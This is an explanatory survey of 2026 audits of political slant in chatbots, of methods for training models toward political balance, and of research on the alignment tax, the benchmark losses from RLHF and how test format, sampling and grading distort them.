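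In 2026, four teams audited current models with very different methods. In the Washington Post's *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, Schaul (2026) put short political questions to the models behind several chatbots. In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, a team led from Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden had six models write texts on issues from that year's Swedish election (Bruinsma, Fredén et al., 2026). Convovo, a research and design studio led by Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, demanded a voting recommendation for the US midterms, as Bot Mutiny reported in *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026). For CITP's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), Princeton researchers studied answers in people's own accounts.

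| Audit | Task | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Post, June | Answer more than two dozen political questions in up to 30 words | GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments 80% of the time; Gemini 3.1 Pro gave both sides more than 90% of the time |
| Chalmers, September | Write essays, speeches and posts about 107 Swedish policy proposals | No model was significantly closer to one party than to another |
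| Convovo, October | Name one candidate in each of 479 US races | When they named a major-party candidate, GPT-6.1 Sol chose the Democrat 97% of the time and Grok 4.7 the Republican 92% |
| Princeton, November | Answer election questions in the ChatGPT accounts of 160 users | ChatGPT almost never recommended a candidate; its memory of a user moved answers slightly toward that user's party |

The Post's word limit, mentioned in AInauten's *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, left little room for a second point of view. But Gemini usually presented both sides, so the limit cannot fully explain GPT-5.5's one-sided answers. According to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, Claude Opus 4.8 gave only left-leaning arguments in 43% of its answers and both sides in the other 57%. Grok 4.3 gave more right-leaning answers than any other model,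 but its answers still leaned left more often than right. Even Arya, which the right-wing platform Gab says it built on "conservative principles", made left-leaning arguments twelve times as often as right-leaning ones.

Bruinsma and colleagues gave the models more space and more natural tasks. They combined the 107 proposals with 77 kinds of writing task and three framings (neutral, for and against) to produce 148,302 texts from the six models. With neutral framing, OpenAI's model wrote mostly balanced text on 77 of the 107 proposals. This looks very different from OpenAI's result in the Post's test, but the tests also differed in language, length, country and possibly model version. When asked to argue for or against a proposal, all six models usually did so.

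The Social Democrats were numerically the closest party to every model, but none of the differences between parties were statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The distance measure is also coarse. It codes every party as agreeing or disagreeing with a proposal, at a strength of 1 or 2, and never as neutral. A model that always wrote perfectly balanced text would therefore be between 1 and 2 points from every party, and all 48 distances in the study fall in that range. Another language model classified the texts, and the researchers had not finished checking its labels against human judgments.

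The clearest result of the Swedish audit was that Grok differed from the other five models. On a scale from −2 (opposed) to 2 (in favor), Grok scored 1.216 on requiring health and education staff to report undocumented migrants, while the others averaged −0.034. On a third legal gender, Grok scored −0.459 and the others averaged 0.827. In Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), Moa Johansson, one of the researchers, connects this with Elon Musk's stated wish to bring Grok closer to his own views.

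Convovo's test left the least room for balance, because its prompt required the models to name one candidate and not "hedge, waffle, or list both sides without deciding". GPT chose the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts, and Grok chose the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic ones, so the models weren't simply picking likely winners.

The headline percentages leave out refusals. The Taiwanese news report *AI也有政黨傾向？* (林, 2026) gives the full counts. Each model responded 1,437 times, three times per race. GPT refused 313 times and Grok 375 times. With refusals included, GPT chose Democrats about 75% of the time and Grok chose Republicans about 66%.

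Both models could search the web, which may have contributed to the slant. A Christian conservative voter guide turned up in 39% of Grok's answers, and posts on X turned up in 41%. When Convovo turned search off and listed the candidates with their parties, Grok refused all three times in 441 of the 479 races, and GPT did so in 43. Because the researchers changed two things at once, it is unclear whether the missing search results or the candidate list made Grok refuse.

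OpenAI objected that Convovo had used the developer interface with a prompt that demands a recommendation, whereas ChatGPT declines to tell people how to vote. Parikh replied that simple prompts could also get the consumer apps to make recommendations, and that those recommendations largely matched the earlier results (Сизов, 2026, *Грок обирає республіканців, а OpenAI обирає демократів*).

The Princeton audit supports OpenAI on ordinary use. Participants put each question to their own ChatGPT account twice with its memory on and twice with it off, and two AI judges rated the answers from −3 (favoring Democrats) to 3 (favoring Republicans). The judges found two outright recommendations among 576 answers to requests for voting advice. With memory on, answers moved slightly toward the user's own party, by 0.10 standard deviations, mainly through what they emphasized. These results are preliminary,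 and because the comparison measures the effect of personalization, it does not show whether ChatGPT leans left or right on average.

None of the four teams tested base models, so their audits cannot show how much of any slant comes from RLHF. Gemini mostly gave both sides, which is evidence against the claim that a left lean is unavoidable. Grok's Republican votes are weaker evidence, since Hagendorff could answer that Grok is less well aligned.

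### Political pressure and training for balance

President Donald Trump's executive order of July 2025 against "woke" AI requires the language models that federal agencies buy to be truthful and to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools". In December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies to write these principles into their contracts. The order does not regulate chatbots sold to the public, though Schaul notes that Democrats feared it would make AI tilt to the right. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* offers some evidence against that. It tested seven chatbots with political quizzes and found that, apart from Grok, they had not changed much in response to politics in Washington.

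Some developers have made political balance a goal. When Meta released new Llama models in 2025, it said that leading models "historically have leaned left" on debated topics and that it wanted Llama to articulate both sides. OpenAI grades its models for slanted framing and one-sided coverage. Anthropic published a test called Paired Prompts, which presents the same task from two opposing political perspectives and compares the answers. The test can detect whether a model writes a better essay for one side, but it may miss a slant in answers to questions that take no side.

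*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) used Anthropic's test to show how easily fine-tuning can make a model less even-handed. The instruct version of Llama 3.1 8B scored 82.0% for even-handedness. After the researchers fine-tuned it on answers written from progressive or conservative viewpoints, it scored 49.8%. When they labeled each training example with its viewpoint and then asked the model for unbiased text, it scored 64.8%. A related model wrote the training texts and graded the results, so the researchers treat the scores as indicating only the direction of the effects.

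Phan and colleagues used reinforcement learning to make a model more politically balanced. For some prompts, the reward is the product of two scores. One is highest when the answer falls midway between a left-leaning and a right-leaning example, and the other rises with the answer's helpfulness, so a balanced but unhelpful answer gets little or no reward. For other prompts, the reward depends only on helpfulness, to stop the model from refusing one side's requests.

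Researchers used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba, on roughly 1,000 prompts and tested it on matched topics such as Obama and Reagan. Its score for consistent framing rose from 20.9% to 61.5%, and its helpfulness score rose from 51.6% to 95.1%. GPT-5.5 scored 38.0% for consistent framing and 76.3% for helpfulness. This is good evidence that reinforcement learning does not inherently push models to one side, and that the direction of any slant depends on what the reward favors.

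The scores do not fully measure fairness, however. The helpfulness score is an average over all answers, so a model that fully helped one side and half-helped the other would score the same as one that gave both sides three-quarters of the help they wanted. Training and grading also relied on language models. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the left-leaning and right-leaning examples that defined the midpoint during training, and GPT-5.5 graded the final test, although the ranking of models stayed the same with other graders. If Gemini's right-leaning examples are milder than what a conservative would write, the midpoint is left of center.

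## The alignment tax and the experiments that found it

A model uses many of the same weights to discuss immigration as to translate French, so training that makes its political answers more careful may also change its translations. Researchers call a loss of this kind the alignment tax. For a given task and a given style of prompt,

alignment tax = score before alignment training − score after it

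A positive number is a loss and a negative number is a gain. *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (Kim, Lian and colleagues, 2026) applies the same definition to an average over five benchmarks, so a gain on one can hide a loss on another.

The measured size of the tax depends on the baseline, so losses can't be compared directly across studies. Ouyang and colleagues compared their RLHF models with GPT-3, a base model, so their figures include any loss caused by supervised fine-tuning. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2024) started from the fine-tuned model, so its figures include only the effect of preference training. Kim and colleagues started from finished instruct models and measured the performance lost by aligning them again.

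The importance of a performance loss also depends on whether people need the task. Ouyang and colleagues point out that classification and question answering, which benchmarks mostly test, made up about 18% of what customers did with OpenAI's models, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. They also use "alignment tax" in a stricter sense, counting only losses that developers cannot repair. They worry that a lasting loss would give people a reason to choose the unaligned model.

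### An alignment prompt

An early test at Anthropic used a long prompt instead of RLHF. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, describe the worry that "aligned models may be weaker than raw or unaligned models". To check, they gave models the same tasks with and without the prompt, which consisted of 14 invented conversations, about 4,600 words in all, in which an assistant is always polite, helpful and accurate.

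The researchers gave two sets of Python programming problems, HumanEval and QuixBugs, to models that had received extra training on code. Small models solved fewer problems with the prompt than without it, probably because they could not process it properly. The models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters solved noticeably more with the prompt, which also reduced toxicity in general-purpose models of the same sizes.

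The prompt slightly lowered the scores of models of every size on LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage. Changing the format of the passages affected the scores much more than the prompt did.

These results are weak evidence about RLHF, because a prompt doesn't alter a model's weights. But Askell and colleagues also trained models to behave as if the prompt were always there, and these models again scored slightly lower on LAMBADA. They warned that more intensive alignment methods might reduce performance more.

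### What InstructGPT lost

Ouyang and colleagues found much larger losses the following year. The table shows their results for models with 175 billion parameters and few-shot prompts.

| Benchmark | GPT-3 | Supervised fine-tuning | RLHF | RLHF with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (F1) | 69.75 | 65.90 | 51.95 | 69.93 |
| DROP (F1) | 35.27 | 35.85 | 27.78 | 33.34 |
| French to English (BLEU) | 39.93 | 35.07 | 26.58 | 36.76 |
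| HellaSwag (% correct) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| RTE (% correct) | 61.4 | 70.0 | 71.1 | 76.5 |

In SQuADv2, the model answers questions about a short text, which does not always contain the answer. DROP's questions require some reasoning, such as finding the second-largest of several percentages. In HellaSwag, the model picks the most plausible continuation of a paragraph, and in RTE it judges whether a passage supports a conclusion. F1 measures how many words the model's answer shares with the expected one, and BLEU measures a similar overlap for translations.

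RLHF lowered the model's scores by about a quarter on SQuADv2 and a third on translation. Without an instruction to be respectful, the RLHF model was about as toxic as GPT-3.

Some of the losses came before reinforcement learning. On HellaSwag, the model with only supervised fine-tuning scored five points below GPT-3, and the RLHF model scored slightly higher than the fine-tuned one. Supervised fine-tuning accounts for 4.9 of the 13.4 points lost on translation and none of the loss on DROP. This split is approximate because RLHF started from a different fine-tuned model. That model had gone through the example answers twice instead of 16 times, with 10% pretraining text mixed in.

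RLHF also improved some scores. On RTE, the finished InstructGPT beat GPT-3 by 15 percentage points, answering about 42 more of the 277 questions correctly. Its summaries of news articles also came closer to the reference summaries.

Larger models also showed an alignment tax, although Askell and colleagues' programming results might have suggested they would not. On SQuADv2, RLHF lowered the 1.3-billion-parameter model's score by 10.8 points, the 6-billion-parameter model's by 10.0 and the largest model's by 17.8. The largest model's scores also fell the most on DROP, translation and HellaSwag.

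In the zero-shot test on DROP, GPT-3 scored 27.5, the fine-tuned model 15.8 and the RLHF model 13.1. Supervised fine-tuning appears to have caused most of this decline, although it caused none in the few-shot test. If four worked passages are enough to restore the fine-tuned model's score, it could still compare percentages. It probably no longer gave answers in the expected form unless the prompt included examples.

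The scoring penalizes correct answers that are not in the expected form. If the expected answer is "25 to 44" and the model writes "people aged 25 to 44", only three of its five words match, so F1 falls from 1 to 0.75. The researchers also cut off every answer at the first line break, so a model that began with an introductory line would get no credit for what followed.

The form of the model's answers may also explain part of the few-shot losses. The large losses were all on tasks where the model had to write its own answer. On HellaSwag, RTE and a test of whether film reviews are positive, the model's answer is whichever of the given options it assigns the highest probability. RLHF lowered the HellaSwag score by three points, raised the RTE score by ten and left the film review score unchanged.

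### Mixing pretraining text into RLHF

To repair the losses, Ouyang and colleagues added a third term to the usual RLHF objective:

average reward − β × KL(π, π₀) + γ × average log π(pretraining text)

The new term is the pretraining objective. It rewards the model for continuing to predict ordinary text well, and γ sets the term's weight. The researchers called the method PPO-ptx. They set γ to 27.8 and used eight samples of GPT-3's pretraining data for every answer generated in RLHF, which doubled the training time.

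PPO-ptx brought the few-shot SQuADv2 score back to GPT-3's level and raised the HellaSwag score above it. It recovered 10.2 of the 13.4 points lost on translation and 5.6 of the 7.5 lost on DROP. Contractors liked its answers about as much as those from plain RLHF. PPO-ptx recovered less without worked examples. Zero-shot SQuADv2 stayed 4.5 points below GPT-3, and zero-shot DROP rose only from 13.1 to 15.2.

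The researchers also tried a seemingly simpler solution on the 1.3-billion-parameter model: a stronger KL penalty, which keeps the model close to an earlier version. They raised β in steps from its usual 0.02 to 2. Even at a hundred times the usual value, scores on SQuADv2 and DROP did not fully recover, and the reward fell sharply.

This is probably because the two terms apply to different text. The KL penalty compares the new model with the old one on answers to customers' prompts. Few of those prompts look like a list of French sentences with translations, so the model can drift on such lists with little effect on the penalty. The pretraining term covers a broad sample of text, including kinds that customers rarely send. Ouyang and colleagues likewise concluded that the pretraining data was critical to restoring performance.

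PPO-ptx did not permanently protect benchmark performance. In a training run twice as long, the small model scored above GPT-3 on SQuADv2 and DROP at first but ended slightly below it.

### Forgetting as the cause

Researchers usually attribute the alignment tax to catastrophic forgetting. A neural network that learns a new task often gets worse at an old one, because training changes weights that both tasks use. The ordinary RLHF objective doesn't reward good translation, so nothing preserves the weights used for translation unless responding to the RLHF prompts also depends on them. This explains why practice on pretraining text repaired much of the damage and longer training made it worse.

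"Forgetting" can mean that the knowledge is gone or that the model no longer uses it when asked. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) summarizes a 2024 study by Kotha and colleagues in support of the second meaning. That study found that fine-tuning skews how a model infers its task instead of erasing its abilities. A model trained on conversations might reply to a French sentence instead of translating it. Training on more pretraining text could correct either problem, so the success of PPO-ptx does not show which one InstructGPT had.

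### How the loss grows with the reward

Lin and colleagues measured the alignment tax over the course of training. They used OpenLLaMA-3B, a small model whose pretraining data is public. They first fine-tuned it on conversations, then trained it on Anthropic's comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. Their main method was rejection sampling, which fine-tunes a model on its own best-scoring answers. They ran ten rounds, each with 2,048 prompts and 32 answers per prompt.

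As the average reward rose from about 5 to almost 7, the French-to-English translation score fell from around 30 BLEU points to below 10. Reading comprehension scores on SQuAD and DROP fell from about 17 to 11. Common-sense question answering rose and then declined, but moved by only about one percentage point in all. Lin and colleagues used the supervised fine-tuned model as the baseline, so supervised fine-tuning cannot have caused these changes. DPO caused less forgetting but also raised the reward less.

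This is the clearest evidence that optimizing a model harder for a reward lowers its performance more. However, it comes from a weak model with 3 billion parameters. Its translation score dropped by more than two-thirds, but this may be because the model often stopped translating, rather than because it lost most of its ability to translate French.

### Averaging the weights

Lin and colleagues then compared ways of reducing the tax, including stopping early, penalizing changes to the weights and training only a small set of added weights. All of them preserved some performance at the cost of some reward. The best trade-off usually came from model averaging, which needs no further training. If θ₀ stands for the weights before RLHF and θ for those after it, the averaged model has the weights

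(1 − α) × θ₀ + α × θ

Suppose one weight is 0.40 before RLHF and 0.60 after. With α = 0.25, the averaged weight is 0.75 × 0.40 + 0.25 × 0.60 = 0.45. With α = 0.5, it is 0.50. The researchers applied the same formula throughout the model's linear layers, where most of its weights are. After a single training run, a developer can try different values of α to choose from a range of compromises.

(Lin and colleagues recommend α = 0.2. Taken literally, this would keep 80% of the old weights, yet they report that it does not reduce the reward. The 0.2 is therefore probably the share of the old model.)

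A model with weights halfway between those from before and after RLHF could keep most of the added reward while suffering much less than half of the benchmark loss. Lin and colleagues explain this in terms of features, the clues a model uses to solve a task. The models before and after RLHF use partly different features, any of which can mislead. The averaged model draws on more of them, and they are less likely to all fail at once. In the researchers' simplified theory, averaging helps most when two tasks have a lot in common.

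Translating and pleasing raters are different tasks, but both depend on representing words well, which happens largely in a model's early layers. The theory therefore predicts that averaging works best there. When Lin and colleagues averaged only the first 8 of the 26 layers and kept the rest as they were after RLHF, reading comprehension and the reward both improved. If averaging only traded one model's strengths for the other's, the reward would have fallen, so this result supports the theory, even though the theory describes a much simpler network.

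Lin and colleagues also developed a version of averaging that chooses a separate ratio for the early, middle and late layers. They tested it on Zephyr-7B-β, a model that other researchers had trained with DPO. The reading score rose from 37.5 to 38.9 and the translation score from 36.6 to 37.2, while the share of answers that GPT-4 preferred to its own rose from 8.1% to 9.3%. These gains are small, and they acknowledge that averaging does not eliminate the tax.

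The study also tested the idea behind PPO-ptx by mixing pretraining text into the training. This beat averaging on reading comprehension but did worse on translation and common sense. Even the largest amount of text tested, four times the alignment data, was only 1.6 billion tokens, or about 0.13% of the model's 1.2 trillion pretraining tokens. A sample that small may contain few examples relevant to some abilities. Most developers also keep their pretraining data private, so others cannot use this method on their models. As in Ouyang and colleagues' experiments, a larger KL penalty helped only partly.

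### Forgetting in newer models

Average scores can hide forgetting, as Harmon and colleagues point out, because learning one fact doesn't make up for losing another. They therefore compared models question by question before and after post-training. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 four-option questions correctly both times, but eight answers have gone from right to wrong and eight others from wrong to right. The average shows no change. Some of the eight losses would be lucky guesses that did not repeat, and the researchers estimate their number from the two error rates:

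guessed right before × wrong after = (0.20 / 3) × 0.20 ≈ 1.3%

This leaves a loss of about 6.7% of the questions.

Harmon and colleagues applied the method to almost 30 combinations of model and training, using 12 benchmarks. Instruction tuning of models such as Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 caused low to moderate forgetting, with the worst losses on questions about culture and general knowledge, while mathematics improved substantially. Larger models forgot less, the reverse of the pattern in InstructGPT. The study covers whole stages of post-training, so it can't show how much of the forgetting came from human preferences. The researchers also count a fact as forgotten whenever the model fails to produce it, even if it is still stored in the weights.

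*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning and found that when both reached similar performance on a new task, reinforcement learning preserved old abilities much better. The amount of forgetting depended on the KL divergence between the fine-tuned and original models, measured on the new task. In the type of reinforcement learning studied, a model learns from its own answers, so it tends to settle on a solution close to what it already does. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate answers from elsewhere, which can move it much further from its original behavior.

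*Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports the same ranking and explains why it is surprising. In theory, reinforcement learning moves probability quickly from one kind of answer to another, while supervised fine-tuning trains the model to cover every kind, so reinforcement learning should cause more forgetting. In a toy model, it did so when the starting distribution had a single peak, but it caused less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning when there were several peaks, which is probably closer to a language model.

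These findings do not fit InstructGPT well, because its losses on SQuADv2, DROP and translation in the few-shot test came mostly from reinforcement learning. One difference is that InstructGPT's reinforcement learning followed supervised fine-tuning and optimized a learned reward, so it was not an alternative way to reach the same performance. If distance from the old model on the new task always determined forgetting, raising the KL penalty a hundredfold should have recovered more of the lost performance. The rule that Shenfeld and colleagues propose may hold only for some kinds of training.

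Some kinds of recall even improve. *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* (2025) reports that reasoning models beat their base versions at recalling structured knowledge, which requires navigating to an answer step by step instead of retrieving a single fact.

A model can also forget earlier alignment training. *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026) reports that when a developer applies DPO several times with different sets of preferences, a later round can weaken behavior that an earlier round taught.

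### The tax and its repairs in 2026

Preference training can still lower the scores of fairly recent models. Kim and colleagues applied DPO to two instruct models, using the harmlessness part of Anthropic's 2022 comparisons, and tested them on knowledge, science questions, programming, mathematics and instruction following. The average score fell from 76.9 to 71.4 for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and from 81.5 to 80.0 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Meta and Alibaba had already post-trained these models, so the losses show the effect of retraining a finished model on those comparisons, not the effect of the companies' own training.

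Much of the loss was avoidable. When the researchers trained Llama on a random 5% of the comparisons, its average fell by only 1.1 points instead of 5.4. They measured alignment as the share of new comparisons in which the model gave the preferred answer the higher probability. That share rose by 7.0 points with the small sample, about four-fifths of the 8.7-point gain with the full dataset.

Some comparisons also did more harm than others. Kim and colleagues sorted them into five groups, roughly by how strongly the original model already favored one of the two answers. Training on the group with the weakest preferences lowered general performance by 0.1 points, while training on the group with the strongest lowered it by 3.5 points and improved alignment less. If the model already prefers the right answer, more training changes its weights without teaching it much, and if it strongly prefers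 the wrong one, reversing that preference takes a large change. Pairs whose answers differ greatly in length are also risky, because length can influence the training more than quality does.

The researchers used these patterns to choose a safer 5% of the data. For Llama, training on this subset lowered general performance by 0.9 points, only slightly less than the 1.1 points lost with a random 5%, but alignment improved by 10.8 points. Training on less data did more to preserve performance than the careful selection, which mostly improved alignment.

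The design of the reward also affects the alignment tax. In *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment*, Kim and Seo (2024) replaced the learned reward model with a simple formula. It favored long, relevant answers without repetition for open-ended questions, but for questions with a definite answer it favored similarity to a reference answer instead of length. Separating the two kinds of question improved preference ratings while keeping the alignment tax small. This suggests that part of the tax comes from rewarding long answers to questions that need short ones.

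Researchers are still developing the older repairs. Kim and colleagues list rehearsing old material, penalizing changes to the model, and merging models, which includes weight averaging. But Harmon and colleagues found that merging did not reliably reduce forgetting across the post-training pipelines they studied, so it is less dependable than Lin and colleagues' results suggested. The results may differ because Lin and colleagues averaged models from just before and just after a single stage of training, while models separated by a longer pipeline may be too different for their average to work well.

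## Experiments that found no loss, and why results disagree

In 2022, the year OpenAI reported InstructGPT's losses, Anthropic ran a similar experiment and found almost none in its larger models. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* compared RLHF models of several sizes with their base versions on seven benchmarks: MMLU, LAMBADA, HellaSwag, the easy and hard parts of ARC, OpenBookQA (elementary science) and TriviaQA (general knowledge). The small models lost accuracy, but the two largest, with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters, beat their base versions when the prompt contained no worked examples and matched them when it did.

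The large models improved on all of the seven except TriviaQA. RLHF also helped with programming. The researchers took models that had already had extra training on Python code and applied RLHF based on ordinary conversations. The models then did better on HumanEval, presumably because they followed instructions better. The researchers gave an "almost-categorical no" to the question of whether alignment training harms a large model's abilities.

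This is good evidence that RLHF need not lower scores, but weaker evidence that it makes a model more capable. If RLHF had added knowledge or reasoning ability, the large RLHF models should have kept their lead when the prompts for both versions included examples. Instead, the two versions scored about the same, so RLHF had probably taught the large models what kind of answer a question calls for, which they could also learn from examples.

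The researchers suggest that their models avoided a loss because they were large, and larger networks forget less when they learn something new. That explanation fits their results and those of Harmon and colleagues, but not InstructGPT, whose largest version had 175 billion parameters and lost the most. The size of the reward models may also matter. OpenAI's had at most 6 billion parameters and Anthropic's had up to 52 billion, and Anthropic found that larger reward models were more robust.

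The two companies also used different tests. InstructGPT lost most in translation and reading comprehension, where the model writes its own answer and gets credit for matching a reference. In Anthropic's tests, the model picks an option or supplies one missing word, except in TriviaQA, where it writes an answer. No experiment has separated these explanations, but the results on small models support a warning from Anthropic's researchers that extrapolating from studies of only small models can be misleading. That warning applies to the steep losses Lin and colleagues found in a model with 3 billion parameters.

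### GPT-4's exam scores

OpenAI gave the multiple-choice parts of 28 exams to GPT-4 before and after RLHF. The average score was 73.7% before and 74.0% after. Each prompt began with solved problems and explanations from a similar exam, and the model wrote its own explanation before choosing a letter. The solved problems gave the base version a clear pattern to follow.

The average hides 15 falls and 13 rises. The table shows some of the largest, along with the number of questions behind each.

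| Exam | Questions | Base | After RLHF | Change in correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT Math | 58 | 91.4% | 86.2% | −3 |
| AP Calculus BC | 45 | 66.7% | 57.8% | −4 |
| AP Microeconomics | 30 | 90.0% | 76.7% | −4 |
| GRE Quantitative | 40 | 57.5% | 67.5% | +4 |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 58.3% | 71.7% | +8 |
| Medical self-assessment (MKSAP) | 1,080 | 77.9% | 74.7% | −34 |

Most of these swings are too small to interpret. A model that can answer 60% of all possible GRE questions would typically score about 8 points above or below 60% on a sample of 40. These scores therefore don't show that RLHF made GPT-4 worse at calculus or better at chemistry.

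The medical result is harder to attribute to chance, but scores on the three sommelier exams, which have 979 questions in total, changed by 23 answers in the opposite direction. Across all 28 exams, the RLHF version answered about seven fewer questions correctly out of more than 3,300. The overall change is close to zero whether exams or questions are weighted equally.

OpenAI did not make this comparison for essays and other written answers, because its way of collecting them probably favors a model that follows instructions. The GPT-4 exam comparison therefore leaves out the kind of task on which InstructGPT lost the most.

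GPT-4's exam results also come from a model that OpenAI had worked to protect from losses. When it launched GPT-4, OpenAI wrote that RLHF does not improve exam performance and that "without active effort, it actually degrades it". OpenAI did not explain what the effort was, but it may have been similar to mixing pretraining text into RLHF, as the company did for InstructGPT. GPT-4 is therefore good evidence that a developer can avoid the loss on multiple-choice exams, though OpenAI's remark is evidence that it would have occurred without that effort.

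### Base models that outscore their instruct versions

*Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (Munjal, Christophe and colleagues, 2026) compared eight base models, ranging from 0.6 billion to a trillion parameters, with their instruct versions. One of its tests was GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The score was pass@20, the share of problems that a model solved in at least one of 20 attempts. The table shows six of the eight pairs.

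| Model | Base, no examples | Instruct, no examples | Base, 8 examples | Instruct, 8 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 86.5% | 84.8% | 83.3% | 85.8% |
| Llama 3B | 56.7% | 61.9% | 73.9% | 81.3% |
| Qwen3 14B | 97.7% | 67.0% | 96.2% | 97.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 90.8% | 58.2% | 95.4% | 91.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 96.6% | 69.9% | 97.1% | 95.8% |
| Kimi K2 | 98.9% | 67.6% | 97.9% | 95.8% |

The instruct version of Llama 3 70B trailed its base version by 32.7 points without examples in the prompt and by 3.9 points with eight. Examples in a prompt do not change a model's weights, so the instruct version had not lost the ability to solve these problems.

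The scores without examples also rank the models implausibly. The smallest instruct model solved 84.8% of the problems, while Kimi K2, more than a thousand times larger, solved 67.6%. Kimi K2 is surely not worse at grade-school arithmetic, so something in the test must have lowered the larger instruct models' scores.

The sampling method is one likely cause. For each base model, Munjal and colleagues took the 20 most probable first tokens and let the model continue from each, which guaranteed 20 different openings. They sampled the instruct models 20 times at a temperature of 0.05, so low that most of the attempts would be nearly identical. Varied attempts are a large advantage in pass@20 because only one of the 20 has to be correct. A model with a 10% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt will succeed at least once in 20 tries with probability 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. Repeating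 nearly the same attempt adds little to the chance of success.

The two kinds of model also answered in different formats. The instruct models had to put their reasoning and answer into JSON, a structured data format, while the base models wrote freely and a small language model extracted their answers. The researchers repaired malformed JSON, but the instruct models still had an extra requirement to meet. Munjal and colleagues make no causal claims about instruction tuning and leave a comparison with identical sampling to future work.

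They also tested the models on MedCalc, a set of about 1,000 clinical calculations. Without examples, the base version won in six of the eight pairs. However, the scores listed for the base versions of SmolLM 3B and Llama 3B are identical in six of seven categories, probably because of a copying error, and these two pairs have the largest gaps. In the other six pairs, the base model won four times and the instruct model twice, by margins of about 3 to 12 points. The unequal sampling also affects these results.

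The choice of grading program alone can create or remove a gap. Math-500 has 500 harder mathematics problems, with answers written in LaTeX, a typesetting language. Under one grader, the instruct version of Qwen3 14B scored 10.8 points below the base version (78.0% against 88.8%). Under another, called Math-Verify, it scored 0.8 points below (84.4% against 85.2%). For Kimi K2, which version scored higher depended on the grader.

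Munjal and colleagues read some of the rejected answers and found correct ones among them. Math-Verify rejected a correct answer of 1/4 when the model used a slightly different LaTeX command for the fraction. Both graders rejected a plain "C" because the answer key had "(C)". On a set of altered, harder problems, the same instruct model scored 39.8% under the first grader and 68.1% under Math-Verify. On Math-500, though, the instruct version of Llama 3B still beat its base version by more than 30 points under either grader.

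### Base models that fail on format

Unfamiliar formats can hurt base models even more. In *LiveFact*, Xu, Jin and colleagues (2026) asked models to label 4,392 claims about recent news as real, fake or ambiguous, with the label in double square brackets. In one setting, models saw only evidence published at least three days before the event, so "ambiguous" was the right label for 84% of the claims. The base version of Llama 3.1 70B scored 5.1 out of 100 in this setting.

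That score is a macro-F1, which averages a model's performance on the three labels. A program that marked every claim "real" would score 4.9, about the same as the base model scored based on how the grading software parsed its output.

The scores of smaller base models support the same conclusion. Over all 12 measures in the benchmark, Llama base models with 1, 3 and 70 billion parameters averaged 21.7, 22.8 and 22.2. A model with 70 times as many parameters should score noticeably higher on a test of reasoning. Xu and colleagues attribute the failure to the required format, not to poor reasoning. Llama 3.3 70B Instruct averaged 55.9, but the difference is weak evidence of how well the two 70B models can judge a news story.

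Even one example in the prompt can greatly raise a base model's benchmark score. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), from the Russian technology company Yandex, compares the company's base model with several others. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the base version of DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored close to zero without examples. With one example that included written reasoning, it solved 38.1% of the problems on the first attempt.

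The same change did not help every model. Nemotron 3 Super, a base model from NVIDIA, rose from 34.7% to 50.4%, but Yandex's model fell from 60.4% to 50.5%. Yandex also used different sampling settings in the two tests, so the example may not account for the whole difference. Yandex suggests that examples can limit how long a model reasons on hard problems. Perhaps no single prompt is fair to every model.

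### Separating ability from format

A simple approximation shows how these effects combine. Let a be the share of questions that a model can solve, and f the share of its correct solutions that it delivers in a form the test accepts. Then

score ≈ a × f

Suppose a base model can solve 90% of the questions but gets credit for only 60% of its correct solutions, so it scores 54%. After post-training, it can solve 85% and gets credit for 95% of those, so it scores 81%. Its score has risen by 27 points even though it can solve fewer questions. If the researchers then add examples to the base model's prompt, and it gets credit for 95% of its correct solutions, it scores about 86%, and the same post-training now appears to lower the score by 5 points. Both calculations are correct, but the first comparison measures what a user gets from a prompt without examples, and the second measures what the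 model can do.

A rough way to estimate ability is to compare each model's best score across several reasonable formats. In Munjal and colleagues' GSM8K results, this reduces the base version's lead from 32.7 points to 3.9 for Llama 3 70B, from 31.2 to 3.0 for Kimi K2, and from 30.7 to 0.3 for Qwen3 14B. For Llama 3B, the instruct version leads by 7.4 points. The base models' remaining leads may come from the more varied sampling they received. Most of the apparent loss was therefore due to format, and it is unclear from these data whether any of it was a loss of ability.

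A fair comparison of a model before and after RLHF would follow these rules:

- Use two checkpoints from the same training run, ideally saved just before and just after the stage in question.
- Test both with and without examples, let each model use a prompt style that suits it, and publish all the results.
- Sample both in the same way, with the same number of attempts, and report the success rate of a single attempt alongside pass@k.
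- Allow enough tokens for the model to finish.
- Extract and grade both models' answers by the same method, check some rejected answers by hand, and count unreadable answers separately from wrong ones.
- Use enough questions, and enough repeated runs, to tell a change of a few points from chance.

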